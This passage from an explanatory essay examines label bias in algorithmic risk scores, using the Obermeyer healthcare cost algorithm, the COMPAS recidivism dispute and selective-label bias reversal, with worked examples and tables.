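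As at Dana's bank, the two descriptions overlap, and an auditor can test only one of them by retraining. Training a model on chronic conditions took one experiment. Testing the other description the same way would require the bills that Black patients would have run up if they had received the same care as white patients, and nobody has that data.

The manufacturer had a reasonable defence for predicting cost. Cost was the industry's usual choice, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted it. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize" someone's needs, is available in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The programme also existed partly to save money. If the hospital had wanted to predict future spending, there would have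 been no label bias.

I think this defence covers only part of the gap.

Care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about savings should therefore have preferred avoidable cost to total cost as the label. That switch alone raises the Black share from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent, and this 6.9-point rise is more than half of the 12.6 points.

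### When another input makes the score worse

A hospital that can't replace its label may make the score worse by adding inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra input can make a model better at predicting the proxy label but worse at predicting the target outcome.

Let *Y* be the target outcome, *Y*′ the proxy label, *X* the inputs a model already has and *Z* the extra input. The short model, *S*, gives the average of *Y*′ among people with the same *X*. The long model, *L*, gives the average of *Y*′ among people with the same *X* and *Z*. Their theorem compares the two models' squared errors on the target outcome:

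E[(*L* − *Y*)²] − E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = {E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*)]} − 2E[Cov(*L*, *Y* | *X*)]

E is the average over everyone, and Var(*Y*′ | *X*) is the variance of the label among people with the same *X*. Cov(*L*, *Y* | *X*) is positive if, among people with the same *X*, those with higher scores from the long model tend to have higher values of the target outcome. If the left side is positive, the extra input has done harm.

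The part in curly brackets is the long model's improvement at predicting the label. It can't be negative, and it counts against the long model. The extra input changes people's scores, and those changes add error on the target outcome unless they track that outcome closely enough for the last term to outweigh the added error.

For a single extra input that enters the prediction linearly, this leads to a simple sign condition. Developers should leave *Z* out if

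sign(E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)]) = −sign(E[Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)])

In words, among people who are alike on the other inputs, *Z* goes up with the label but down with the target outcome, or the reverse. *Z* also does harm if it is unrelated to the target outcome but changes the predictions. Even a relationship in the right direction may be too weak to prevent harm. In this linear case, the theorem implies that a *Z* that goes up with the label does harm whenever its covariance with the target outcome is less than half its covariance with the label.

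Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the condition with policing, where arrest is used as a proxy for offending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has little effect on whether they offend. Police in that neighbourhood catch a larger share of offences, so the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences for the same record. That person will probably also offend less in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood in a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of offending.

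But developers can usually compute only one of the two signs, because their data show how *Z* relates to the label but not how it relates to the target outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 real felony cases from one American county, but had to simulate who reoffended. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about offending and hurt under others.

Health data allow a better test, because they include a measure of need. The researchers used the public version of Obermeyer and colleagues' dataset, which contains artificial records that imitate the real ones, and trained two models to predict cost. The long model had 150 inputs, including age, sex, race and past spending. The short one had 128, all about current health. For each model, they counted the patients it would have enrolled who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The short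 model would have enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and more Black patients too.

Using past spending as an input did harm here because the label was also spending. The same input might have been useful with a health label, so an auditor who blamed the inputs for the loss could find that the loss disappeared once the hospital changed the label. The order of the changes therefore affects how much of the loss is attributed to the inputs, just as order affected how the gap at Dana's bank was divided.

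The result also does not mean that race should always be left out of a model. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a case where the problem was in an input, because family history records were less complete for Black patients. A model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved the model's calibration and raised the proportion of Black patients in the higher-risk half from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent.

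### Looking for a distorted label in a small sample

Obermeyer and colleagues needed tens of thousands of records and had to know what to compare. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method meant to flag a possible problem using far fewer records. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The researchers take people from one group who have the same label, such as Black patients with high costs, and measure how the reconstruction error falls as the network is given more of their records. They use the shape of that curve to estimate how many people the network needs to learn the pattern. If the estimates for two groups differ a lot, the same label may be picking out different kinds of people in each.

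They tried the method on 1,024 patients from the healthcare cost data, half Black and half white. When the label was total cost, the two races differed by 0.47 among high-risk patients. The scale is logarithmic, so one race needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method therefore picked the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had favoured, using 3 per cent of the data.

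That is encouraging, but the answer was already known. The method also measures something slightly different from label bias, which is a mismatch between the label and the target outcome. It measures whether people with the same label look alike across groups, so a correct label could look suspicious if a disease really does take different forms in two groups. In a national health survey, AEquity rated death within five years as a better label than death within one year, because Black and white people differed less on it. The five-year label is little help to a doctor who needs to know who is in danger this year. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a difference, and that someone who finds a distorted label will still need to collect better labels.

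Another approach is to test whether a model is predicting something it should not. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts one or more acceptable stand-ins for the target outcome better than it predicts an unacceptable one, such as race. The test doesn't require the target outcome itself. Passing is evidence that the model predicts the acceptable stand-ins better, but failing is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. The choice of unacceptable quantity matters. The hospital's score might well have passed if that quantity were race, since average scores for the two races were nearly the same, so high spending would have been a more revealing choice.

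### What has changed since 2019

The study gave auditors a definition of bias that they could apply elsewhere. Milliman (2020), which sells risk models, used it to test its own. But hospitals and insurers still use cost to choose patients. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024), a review of seven disputed health algorithms, describes predicting patients' future expenses as a common way to fill these programmes. In December 2024, UCLA Health began using a new cost model to enrol some of its older patients. According to the trial record, UCLA's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, the model picks the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs each month, and a random half of them get an invitation. The trial should show whether the programme helps those patients, but not whether sicker people with lower predicted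 costs missed out, because the trial excludes them. None of its listed outcomes compares racial groups.

Some later checks for bias repeat only the step that the 2019 tool passed. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), tested its cost model by comparing predicted with observed costs for each racial group. It also compared error rates in predicting hospital and emergency visits, which, like costs, measure care received. *Screening for the high-need population* checked whether one hospital's own records missed patients who had been using other hospitals, and found no significant difference by race or insurance. That check is useful for testing whether the records are complete, but it cannot identify people who needed care and didn't get it anywhere.

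A risk score may be poorly calibrated even on cost. Avalere Health's *Assessing the MA Risk-Adjustment Model’s Accuracy Among Subpopulations* examined the model that sets Medicare's payments to private insurers. As the number of diagnosed conditions rose, the model increasingly overpredicted costs for white members and began to underpredict them for Black and Hispanic members. This kind of gap suggests a problem with the model's inputs or formula, so changing the label would not be the obvious first fix.

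### Need and benefit

The label test compares a label with a target outcome, so it depends on choosing the right target. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted the assumption that the sickest patients gain most from care management. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt it. A comatose patient on a ventilator has great needs but can't make use of a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin might avoid a crisis with a little help.

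Researchers compared two groups of clinics serving 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. One group kept ranking patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while the other switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce those events. The researchers estimate that the switch led to 92.4 fewer of them per 1,000 patient-months. The size of the effect needs confirming, because the clinics were not assigned at random and most of the researchers work for the company that provided the care. But if benefit is the right target, a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, and a model trained on it could pass the 2019 test while directing help to patients who would benefit less.

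Using benefit as the label can also introduce distortions. Sheth and colleagues measured benefit in visits avoided, a measure that can show little benefit for patients who rarely get to a hospital. Coots and colleagues describe a similar worry about models that rank people for lung cancer screening by the years of life they would gain. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, for reasons that include income and where they live, so such a model may partly predict those disadvantages.

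### When the second label is distorted too

The test's most serious weakness is that the second measure may share the fault of the first. A chronic condition enters the record only after the patient sees a doctor. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, classify a documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease and warn that a label may reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of illness. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them.

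If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health at equal scores was larger than 26.3 per cent, and a model trained on diagnoses would still select too few Black patients. The finding of bias would still hold, but the 12.6 points would understate the gain from a perfect label. In another setting, one group might visit doctors more often and so collect more diagnoses for the same level of illness. Comparing diagnoses at equal scores could then suggest a bias that isn't there.

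Changing the label also does not change the inputs. The hospital's health model still used insurance claims, which contain little information about sick people who rarely see a doctor.

Laboratory results are harder to distort than diagnoses, so their agreement with the count of conditions matters. But they exist only for patients who were tested, and instruments can also be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and whose accuracy varies across racial groups.

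The best protection is a measurement that doesn't depend on who seeks care. Coots and colleagues built a diabetes label from a national survey that gave participants a blood test and also asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. They point out that if the label used only the answers to that question, a model could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to doctors. A hospital could similarly invite a random sample of its patients for an examination, including those it rarely sees. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a subset of people when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. The sample might be too small to train a model on, but it could show whether the diagnoses miss more illness in one group than another.

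## When the true outcome is never recorded: recidivism tools

The hospital's auditors could use blood tests and diagnoses as a second measure of need, but courts have no second measure of whether a defendant reoffends. Recidivism tools, which estimate the risk of reoffending, learn from arrests, convictions or returns to prison, all of which depend on what police and courts do as well as what the defendant does. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. The tools are meant to predict reoffending but are usually trained on rearrest, and nobody can check whether the two match for each defendant.

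Over 60 per cent of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses recidivism tools when deciding whom to release before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial recidivism tool from Northpointe, now called Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived in jail. The software then gave each of them a score from 1 to 10, which the county used mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants.

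For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them, by name and date of birth, to criminal records up to 1 April 2016. It counted people as recidivists if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, and it treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. In the table, the miss rate is the share of recorded recidivists whom the tool did not flag, and precision is the share of flagged people who became recorded recidivists.

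| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on two gaps. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been flagged. Among those with a new arrest, white people were much more likely than Black people not to have been flagged.

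Northpointe replied that precision was the right test and that COMPAS passed it, since a flag meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for either race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested calibration across the whole range of scores in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and COMPAS passed that too. Both sides used the same counts, but ProPublica grouped people by whether they were rearrested and compared their scores by race, while its critics grouped people by score and compared their rearrest rates by race.

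Criminal history explains part of the gap in false positives. Chouldechova found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio fell to 1.7 after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge. But the same police forces produce both the record of prior offences and the label, so adjusting for prior offences may also remove some of the bias an auditor is looking for.

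### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that if a tool has equal precision in two groups with different base rates, its error rates can't all be equal. Take a group in which a share *p* has a new arrest. The tool flags some of these people correctly, and their share of the group is *p* × (1 − miss rate). If precision is 60 per cent, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones, so multiplying the correct flags by (1 − precision)/precision gives the wrong ones. Dividing by the share with no new arrest, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

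false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a city's tool scores 1,000 defendants from the north side and 1,000 from the south side, with a precision of 60 per cent and a miss rate of 40 per cent on both sides. The base rate on the north side is 50 per cent. The tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who have a new arrest and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who don't, so its false positive rate is 40 per cent. The base rate on the south side is 40 per cent. The tool correctly flags 240 of the 400 people who have a new arrest and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who don't, so its false positive rate is about 27 per cent.

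Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They wanted a score of 0.3 to mean a 30 per cent chance of the outcome in each group, and they wanted average scores to match across groups, both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. A tool can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

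A few lines of algebra show why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its members who have the outcome, and *x* the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Rearranged, this is *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so *p* must be too. The exception is a perfect tool, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, making the division impossible. The argument holds however the scores were produced, so it applies equally to a judge's own estimates.

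Base rates account for much, but not all, of the COMPAS gap. Putting the white base rate into the formula, while keeping the precision and miss rate for Black defendants, lowers their false positive rate from 44.8 to 27.5 per cent, which is still 4 points above the white rate. Giving white defendants the Black base rate raises theirs from 23.5 to 38.3 per cent. Base rates therefore account for 17 or 15 points of the 21-point gap, depending on which group's base rate is replaced, as with the gap at Dana's bank. Both figures describe the formula rather than a real intervention, because a real change in the base rate would probably also change precision or the miss rate.

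Chouldechova calculated that if the tool's false positive rate for Black defendants were to match the rate for white defendants while its precision stayed at 59 per cent, it would miss around 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

### One set of records, two explanations

These calculations all use recorded arrests, and as at Dana's bank, different explanations fit the same counts. Southsiders may really reoffend less, or half the people on each side may reoffend while police catch every reoffender in the north but only 400 of the 500 in the south. The false positive rates are 40 and 27 per cent either way, so we can't tell from them whether the gap comes from people's behaviour or from policing.

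Assuming equal reoffending does not make the tool fair either. The records list the 100 southsiders who reoffended but escaped arrest as people who did not reoffend. The tool's true performance on the south side depends on how many of them it had flagged.

| South side, if half truly reoffend | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flagged none of the 100 | 32% | 52% | 60% |
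| It flagged 60 of them | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| It flagged all 100 | 12% | 32% | 85% |
| North side, for comparison | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The middle case, in which the tool flags hidden reoffenders at the same rate as recorded ones, is perhaps the most natural. Label bias then hides part of the unfairness, since the true gap in false positive rates is 20 points and the recorded gap is 13. A flag would also be a more reliable sign of reoffending for a southsider than for a northsider, although precision is equal in the records.

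### An error the audit introduced

Auditors can distort records too. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year file included 998 people it should have left out, all of them recidivists. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody the county scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did.

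| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Precision, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Precision, white defendants | 59% | 49% |

The error did not affect people with no new arrest, so the false positive rates, which depend only on those people, did not change. The miss rate barely changed, because 62 per cent of the extra recidivists had been flagged, compared with 63 per cent of the recidivists who belonged in the file.

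ProPublica's headline finding therefore held after its mistake was corrected. The correction weakened the rebuttals more, because the racial gap in precision grew from about 4 percentage points to about 6. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both used ProPublica's file without noticing the problem, and for years researchers also used it to test new definitions of fairness. As an estimate of Broward County's recidivism rate, the 45.1 per cent figure was nearly 9 points too high because of ProPublica's mistake, not because of COMPAS, the police or the defendants.

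A smaller problem came from matching records by name and birth date. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75 per cent of them.

### How much hidden offending would overturn a finding

An auditor who can't observe reoffending can still work out how distorted the label would have to be before a conclusion failed. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) do this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They borrow sensitivity analysis from studies of cause and effect, where researchers report how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to cancel a result.

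Their main analysis assumes that police never arrest people for offences they did not commit, and that the records capture every Black defendant who reoffends. They call both assumptions implausible but make them to simplify the algebra. The second matters less than it might seem, because one can read the unrecorded white reoffenders as only the excess over unrecorded Black reoffenders. An appendix shows how to drop this second assumption.

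Let α be the share of all white defendants who reoffended without a recorded arrest. Let *F* be the share of white defendants with a flag and no new arrest, and *N* the share with no new arrest. The true false positive rate then lies between two limits:

(*F* − α)/(*N* − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ *F*/(*N* − α)

The lower limit applies if the tool flagged all the hidden reoffenders, and the upper limit if it flagged none. In ProPublica's counts, *F* is 0.142 and *N* is 0.606. Setting α at 0.12 raises the white reoffending rate to the rate recorded for Black defendants. The true white false positive rate would then be between 5 and 29 per cent, while the Black rate would stay at 45 per cent. The white miss rate would be between 37 and 60 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for Black defendants.

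Even if policing caused the whole difference in base rates, no arrangement of the hidden reoffenders would close either gap in COMPAS's error rates. These limits are strong evidence against the conclusion many people drew from the impossibility results, that the gaps were a harmless by-product of different base rates.

The true gaps may also be wider than the recorded ones. The gap in false positives is wider if COMPAS flagged more than 23 per cent of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in miss rates is wider if it flagged less than 52 per cent of them. At least one of these conditions must hold, so on these assumptions any hidden reoffending among white defendants means that at least one gap is wider than recorded.

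A small share of hidden reoffenders, people whose reoffending was never recorded, could overturn COMPAS's good result on calibration. If 7 per cent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS would fail a standard regression test of calibration however they were spread across the scores, and 4 per cent could be enough for some spreads. In a second test, which compares the races score by score, 20 hidden reoffenders among about 2,450 white defendants would be enough if all 20 had a score of 8. If at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, the number rises to 30.

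The same method can also weaken a finding of bias. A tool the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overstate the risk for white offenders. The apparent bias would disappear if 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9 per cent of all those who reoffended, had escaped arrest.

These arrangements are extreme, and nothing in the data makes it likely that 20 hidden reoffenders all had the same score. The analysis also doesn't estimate α, which must come from elsewhere. It is useful for showing which conclusions need outside evidence about policing before anyone relies on them. Without further assumptions, the limits can be too wide to help. With α at 0.12, the chance that COMPAS ranks a white reoffender above a white non-reoffender could be anywhere from 51 per cent (almost useless) to 84 per cent (very good).

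Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extended the approach to other measures of fairness and to several kinds of bias at once. They examined 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness and judged that 69 per cent had a biased proxy label. Comparisons of precision were the most sensitive to faults in the data, and comparisons of selection rates, which don't use the outcome, were the least sensitive.

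### Are arrests for violent crime a better label?

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by predicting only violent rearrest, because they have reason to think that police distort these records less. The racial mix of attackers described by victims roughly matches that of people arrested for violence, and officers have less freedom to ignore a serious assault than a bag of cannabis. The contrast is clearest for drug arrests. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

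Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested the assumption on about 3.5 million violent offences that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often these offences led to an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
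|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every offence, though the differences for rape and murder were small. If these figures are right, a tool trained on arrests for violent crime would tend to understate reoffending among Black people, whereas the usual worry about drug arrests is that they overstate it.

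Much of the difference came from where the offences happened. Simple assaults led to an arrest 26 per cent of the time in Memphis and 54 per cent of the time in the Nashville area. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5 per cent of those with a white one, so the statewide arrest rates for the two groups were 20 points apart. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

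Arrest rates may be low in places like Memphis because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The researchers think both may contribute, but their data don't show how much witnesses cooperated. They also used regression to try to isolate the effect of an offender's race, but even the direction of the estimated effect changed with the sample of crimes. They conclude that such models can't give a causal estimate.

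The data also leave out crimes that nobody reported and mostly count Hispanic people as white. Some agencies may not have submitted incidents that ended without an arrest, which could create false differences between places. The files don't identify offenders, so nobody can use them to follow a person from one offence to the next and correct a tool's labels.

Violent arrests are therefore a reasonable way to check whether heavier policing of Black people created the whole racial gap in a label. They are a poor measure for comparing people across cities or types of crime. A tool trained on them would badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders, since only about a quarter of reported rapes lead to an arrest. Violent rearrest is also hard to predict because it is rare. ProPublica found that only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime had a violent rearrest.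 If a court also cares about burglary, switching to violent arrests would change the outcome being predicted as well as the label used to measure it.

Other labels involve similar trade-offs. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, notes that a conviction, unlike an arrest, has been tested in court, and that a return to prison does not always mean a new crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear in court, as more reliable. Failure to appear is a good label for predicting whether a defendant will turn up for trial, but it reveals little about reoffending.

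### Estimating the offences that police miss

Researchers can use surveys to estimate hidden offending, at least for groups. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used surveys to study four recidivism scores with published formulas. Two belong to the Public Safety Assessment, one predicting any new arrest and the other a violent one. The others are Virginia's pretrial tool and Britain's OGRS3.

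The researchers drew 10,000 people from the records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated their scores. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. The scores differed little, as one would expect of formulas that rely on arrests and age but not race.

They then estimated how many offences lay behind the arrests. For drugs and drunk driving they used a national survey that asks people about their own offences and arrests, and for most other crimes they used a survey of victims. They divided each group's number of arrests by its arrest rate, the share of offences that lead to an arrest. If police make an arrest for one drug offence in 20, 10 arrests imply 200 offences, but if the rate is one in 10, they imply 100. The researchers distributed the unrecorded offences at random among people in the group, with more going to those with more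 arrests, and matched everyone again on the resulting part-real, part-simulated histories.

| Score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are in percentage points of each score's range. Among people with similar estimated offending, all four scores were clearly higher for Black people. An audit that matched people only on arrests would have missed most of this difference, because it would have treated the distorted record as accurate. The gap was smaller for the violent-arrest score than for the Public Safety Assessment's other score, which fits the view that violent records are less distorted, but it was still nearly 5 points.

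The sizes of the gaps are less certain. The arrest rates are national, but the people all come from one county. Self-reports may be inaccurate, and the surveys miss people in prison. Zilka and colleagues also couldn't measure two quantities in the simulation from the data: how much of a group's offending is by people who have already been arrested, and how closely a person's hidden offences follow their recorded ones. They varied both over a wide range, and the Black–white gaps persisted. The Hispanic–white comparison was much less stable, which they attribute to poor data.

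The study is also narrower than it may seem. It compares people with similar pasts, so it measures the effect of using arrests in place of offences as inputs to a tool. It does not show who would go on to reoffend. A developer might respond by dropping inputs that reflect policing more than behaviour, such as the neighbourhood data that *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns about, but choosing which inputs to drop requires knowing who actually reoffended, which is never recorded.

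### Following defendants over time

The length of follow-up can also change an audit's result. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) reanalyzes the Broward County records, comparing how soon Black and white defendants with the same level of COMPAS risk had a new arrest. It uses survival analysis, which counts each person for as long as the records cover them. Someone with only 14 months of follow-up contributes 14 months of information, so the method does not need the two-year cut-off that caused problems in ProPublica's analysis.

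They followed a sample of 8,690 people from first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records. They checked for a racial difference at every point during follow-up. Checking so often would normally produce false alarms, so they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times within each risk group and counted a difference only if it exceeded what shuffling usually produced.

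In the low-risk group, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than white defendants. The difference first became detectable at day 270. By the end of the records, 22.6 per cent of the Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 17.3 per cent of the white defendants. The finding held when the researchers compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale, and when they moved a tenth of the low-risk Black defendants up a category and a tenth of the medium-risk white defendants down.

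Neither the medium-risk nor the high-risk group showed a significant difference between Black and white defendants. This is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem, because those groups were smaller. Only 396 white defendants were high-risk, compared with 2,362 who were low-risk. The raw rates for medium-risk defendants were 35.6 per cent for Black defendants and 31.5 per cent for white defendants, a gap not much smaller than the one in the low-risk group.

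The difference may have begun before day 270, which is when enough arrests had accumulated for the test to detect it. Data from a larger county might have revealed it sooner. Still, the result shows that an audit with six months of follow-up could have found COMPAS even-handed in a group where one with longer follow-up would not.

To interpret the difference, Han and colleagues assume that race does not directly affect when someone reoffends among people with the same score and circumstances. Under that assumption, a racial difference between people with equal scores must come from circumstances that the score leaves out. They suggest unequal access to housing, work and support after release, and cite evidence that support services reduce rearrest most among Black participants. They add that heavier policing after release could also contribute.

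The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it still uses rearrest as its outcome. If Black defendants rated low-risk reoffend more because they struggle to find housing, the score understates their risk. If they reoffend no more than white defendants but live where police make more arrests, the score may be accurate about offending and the rearrest label wrong. Telling the two apart would require a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the police, such as confidential interviews with a sample of released defendants. Even that would not cover defendants whom judges kept in jail.

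## When outcomes are missing for some people

A court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned. Similarly, an employer sees only the work of the people it hired. Outcomes recorded only for the people a decision selected are called selective labels. A model trained on them learns from an unrepresentative group, and an auditor who checks the model against them tests it on the same group. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known this problem as verification bias, which arises when doctors order the definitive test for only some patients.

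Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that when outcomes are missing for some people, a model trained on a prejudiced institution's records can be biased in the opposite direction from the institution.

### How a prejudice can reverse

Their main example is a police officer who has stopped a pedestrian and must decide whether to search for contraband. The officer considers facts that end up in the data, such as the person's age and the location, and others that don't, such as how the person behaves. In the model, the officer searches if

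chance of contraband ≥ *c* − *τ*

The chance is the officer's own estimate, and *c* is the ordinary threshold for a search. *τ* (tau) is the officer's extra willingness to search members of one group and is zero for everyone else. It may come from dislike, a lower burden of searching them or a mistaken belief.

Imagine that police stop 1,000 people from a city's north side and 1,000 from its south side, and that the recorded facts are the same for all of them. In each group, 200 people behave very suspiciously, and 30 per cent of them carry contraband. Another 300 behave slightly suspiciously, and 10 per cent of them carry it. The other 500 seem relaxed, and 2 per cent of them carry it. In total, 100 people in each group, or 10 per cent, carry contraband.

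Officers search southsiders if the chance of finding contraband is at least 25 per cent, but their prejudice lowers the threshold for northsiders by 17 points, to 8 per cent. They search 200 southsiders and find contraband on 60 (30 per cent), and search 500 northsiders and find it on 90 (18 per cent). A model trained on the search results, without information about behaviour, predicts 30 per cent for southsiders and 18 per cent for northsiders. If the police then used the model to choose whom to search, they would pick southsiders, the group that officers had treated better. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

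The proof splits the model's prediction into the group's true rate and the amount by which the rate among searched people exceeds it. The prediction is 10 + 20 for southsiders and 10 + 8 for northsiders. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less suspicious, so the second number can only fall or stay the same. If *τ* reached 25 points, officers would search every northsider and the model would correctly predict 10 per cent for them.

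The same logic applies to hiring. If a manager holds one group to a higher standard, the few members who get jobs will be unusually good, and a model trained on their performance will overrate the group's other applicants. If the manager holds a group to a lower standard, the model will underrate it, at least compared with a model trained on an even-handed manager's hires.

That comparison matters because the theorem describes how prejudice shifts a prediction, not which group ends up with the higher one. Suppose twice as many northsiders carried contraband at each level of suspicion. Unprejudiced officers would find it on 60 per cent of the northsiders they searched, and prejudiced officers on 36 per cent. A model trained on the prejudiced searches would predict a lower risk for northsiders than one trained on the fair searches, but still a higher risk than for southsiders.

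### When the model copies the prejudice

The reversal disappears if the developers choose a different label. They could train the model to predict whether officers searched a person, or use the search results but count everyone officers did not search as carrying nothing. The table applies each choice to the original example, in which 10 per cent of each group carry contraband.

| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Northsiders | Southsiders |
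|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | Only those searched | 18% | 30% |
| The officer's decision to search | Everyone stopped | 50% | 20% |
| Contraband, with unsearched people counted as having none | Everyone stopped | 9% | 6% |

Both alternatives rate northsiders as riskier, and Rambachan and Roth prove that the predictions for northsiders rise or stay the same as officers become more prejudiced. Prejudice changes the label itself in these two rows, while in the first row it changes only who is in the data.

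Employers often choose the second kind of label, as in the simulated screener that Li and colleagues trained on a firm's hiring decisions. But both mechanisms could have affected that screener, because its training data covered only people whom recruiters had chosen to interview. If recruiters had set a higher bar for Black applicants, those interviewed would have been stronger, which would have raised the model's predictions for the group. Any prejudice among the managers who made the final choice would have lowered those predictions.

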